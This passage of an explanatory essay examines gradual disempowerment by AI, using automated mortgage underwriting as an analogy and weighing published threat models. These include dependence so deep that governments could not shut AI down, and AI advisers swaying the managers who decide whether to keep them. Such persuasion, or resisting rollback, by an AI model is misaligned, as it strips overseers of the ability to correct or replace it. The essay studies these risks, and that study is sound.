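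Differences between countries could slow the process or provide examples of a better approach. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI to protect human influence would fall behind those that don't, leaving the strongest economies with the least human control. They support rules that require human oversight but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading a rule when the use of AI it forbids is more valuable. Mowshowitz doubts that overseers would achieve much if they couldn't judge the decisions and knew they might lose their jobs for arguing with the AI.

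Courts, protests and legislatures have forced governments to withdraw automated systems, so explicit human control still works at least some of the time. But all of those governments still depended on their citizens. Cases from lending are also limited evidence, because they show people regulating one industry while people still run society's other institutions. They hardly test whether several institutions could fail together.

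### What people would be losing

Critics also complain that nobody has defined the control humanity is supposed to lose. Even today, a majority of citizens who wanted to shut down a data centre could not be sure of doing so quickly. Humanity may never have had control in the sense of deciding its future together.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even long discussions of the subject often leave control undefined. They propose that someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals, which are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. This requires:

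- the ability to set goals and change them later;
- a working loop of observing the situation, deciding what to do and acting;
- enough power and flexibility to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinates or subsystems whose own goals fit the main goal.

On this definition, control depends on whose goals are in question and at what level. A lender that wants to lose less than 1 percent of the money it lends may have full control over that goal even if its underwriters cannot change any decision. Ellen Marsh, whose goal is to buy a house, may have no control over the outcome. In this example, the lender has kept control, the underwriters have lost it, and Marsh may have had little to begin with, so automation has not taken control from people in general.

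The definition exposes an ambiguity in "human disempowerment". If ten people owned all advanced AI and it obeyed them, humans would still control the future, but nearly everyone would have lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this danger but focus on power passing to AI systems themselves. Strong government control over AI might keep power from passing to AI systems but give it to a few people instead. Jedlička suggests that the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy could let it restrain AI, but the party would hold that control, and ordinary citizens might have no more influence than before.

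The conclusion is vague, but it can still describe a real danger, and parts of it are measurable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Such measures can mislead, as override rates can. A company could let AI make 95 percent of its decisions and still firmly control its own goals. Managers who sign off on everything could also be following advice they don't understand. A better test would be whether people could change an institution's goals, and whether its behaviour then changed.

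### Taking decisions back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they hand over decisions and also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. They can still recover as long as they have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to make the change.

Several writers have explained how those means could disappear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence in which AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, and stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people would eventually be unable to roll back the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose it, and most of them would by then be AI systems. In one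 version of Critch's production web scenario, governments conclude that shutting the companies down would mean fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tried to model how long the process would take. In the model, governments respond to visible crises and neglect long-term problems. They bypass human experts because AI is faster, the experts leave, and eventually too few remain to rebuild human judgment. In simulations, governments pass this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they adopt the usual safeguards. These figures come from the model's equations, not from data on real governments. The model also assumes a level of human capacity below which recovery becomes infeasible, so it is not evidence that such a level exists.

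Lending provides some evidence for part of the premise. A lender without underwriters cannot return to human decisions quickly or cheaply, and the successful returns elsewhere came after only a few years of automation. But no large US mortgage lender is known to have tried to give up automated underwriting after decades of using it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reversal grows more expensive, but does not show that it ever becomes unaffordable.

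Returning work to people gradually would usually be easier than doing it suddenly. A lender could keep its software running for two years while it trained underwriters, and then transfer a few more applications to them each month. If it had to switch the software off tomorrow, it would have to stop lending, but its customers could borrow elsewhere. If software ran a country's food deliveries and people needed a year to relearn the work, the country could stop relying on the software only while it still worked, because nobody could wait a year for food.

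The reason for abandoning AI decision-making therefore matters. People who merely preferred human decisions could plan a slow return to them, as long as they could afford it and rivals did not overtake them. But there might not be time for a slow return if people had discovered that the AI was working against them.

### Lending and advanced AI compared

Lending could make the danger look smaller than it is, because credit scoring automates only one narrow task. The underwriters it displaced could find other work, and they could still vote, earn and spend as before. An AI that replaced people in most jobs would leave them fewer other jobs to move to.

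Human institutions also kept control of the rules. Fannie Mae's staff could change Desktop Underwriter, Congress could order a review of credit scores, and the housing regulator could admit a rival to FICO. This took years, but none of the people involved needed FICO's permission or relied on its software to decide what to do. Advanced AI could replace or advise people at each of these levels. The analysts who look for faults in the lending model might use a similar model, and so might the regulator who reads their report. The people who could order a return to human decisions, and those who could train new underwriters, would then depend on AI too.

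A credit score also cannot argue for its own use, so FICO had to hire people to defend its prices and market position. A capable AI adviser could influence the managers who decide whether to keep it, even if it had no goal of staying in use. If managers keep the AI advisers they find most persuasive, such advisers will become more common.

In other ways, the example of lending could make the danger look larger than it is. Lending is unusually easy to automate because lenders make millions of similar decisions and learn within a few years whether most borrowers repay. A government deciding whether to go to war has few similar cases to learn from and may never agree on whether it chose well. Competition pushes institutions towards AI less strongly when nobody can show that AI decides better. Christiano would expect institutions to adopt some measurable substitute for success, but they do not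 always have to.

US mortgage lenders also automated under pressure from two dominant loan buyers, and bank supervisors discouraged overrides. Most industries have no such buyers or supervisors. A refused borrower usually learns nothing about others the same software refused, but if people across a whole society lost their jobs or influence, they would have many more chances to notice and organise.

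Finally, advanced AI could make human control cheaper. An AI system could read Marsh's letter from the hospital, point out what the credit score had missed and prepare the case for an underwriter in a few minutes, which might make review profitable again for small loans. It could also train new underwriters after the experienced ones had retired. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a similar use in politics, where AI delegates would represent people's interests faster than people could themselves.

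How much this helps depends on whether people can check the assistant's work. An underwriter who learned the job from experienced colleagues can notice when the AI's summary leaves out something important. If she learned it entirely from the AI, she may miss the same things it does, and a lender relying on her to catch the AI's mistakes would discover them only when the loans defaulted.
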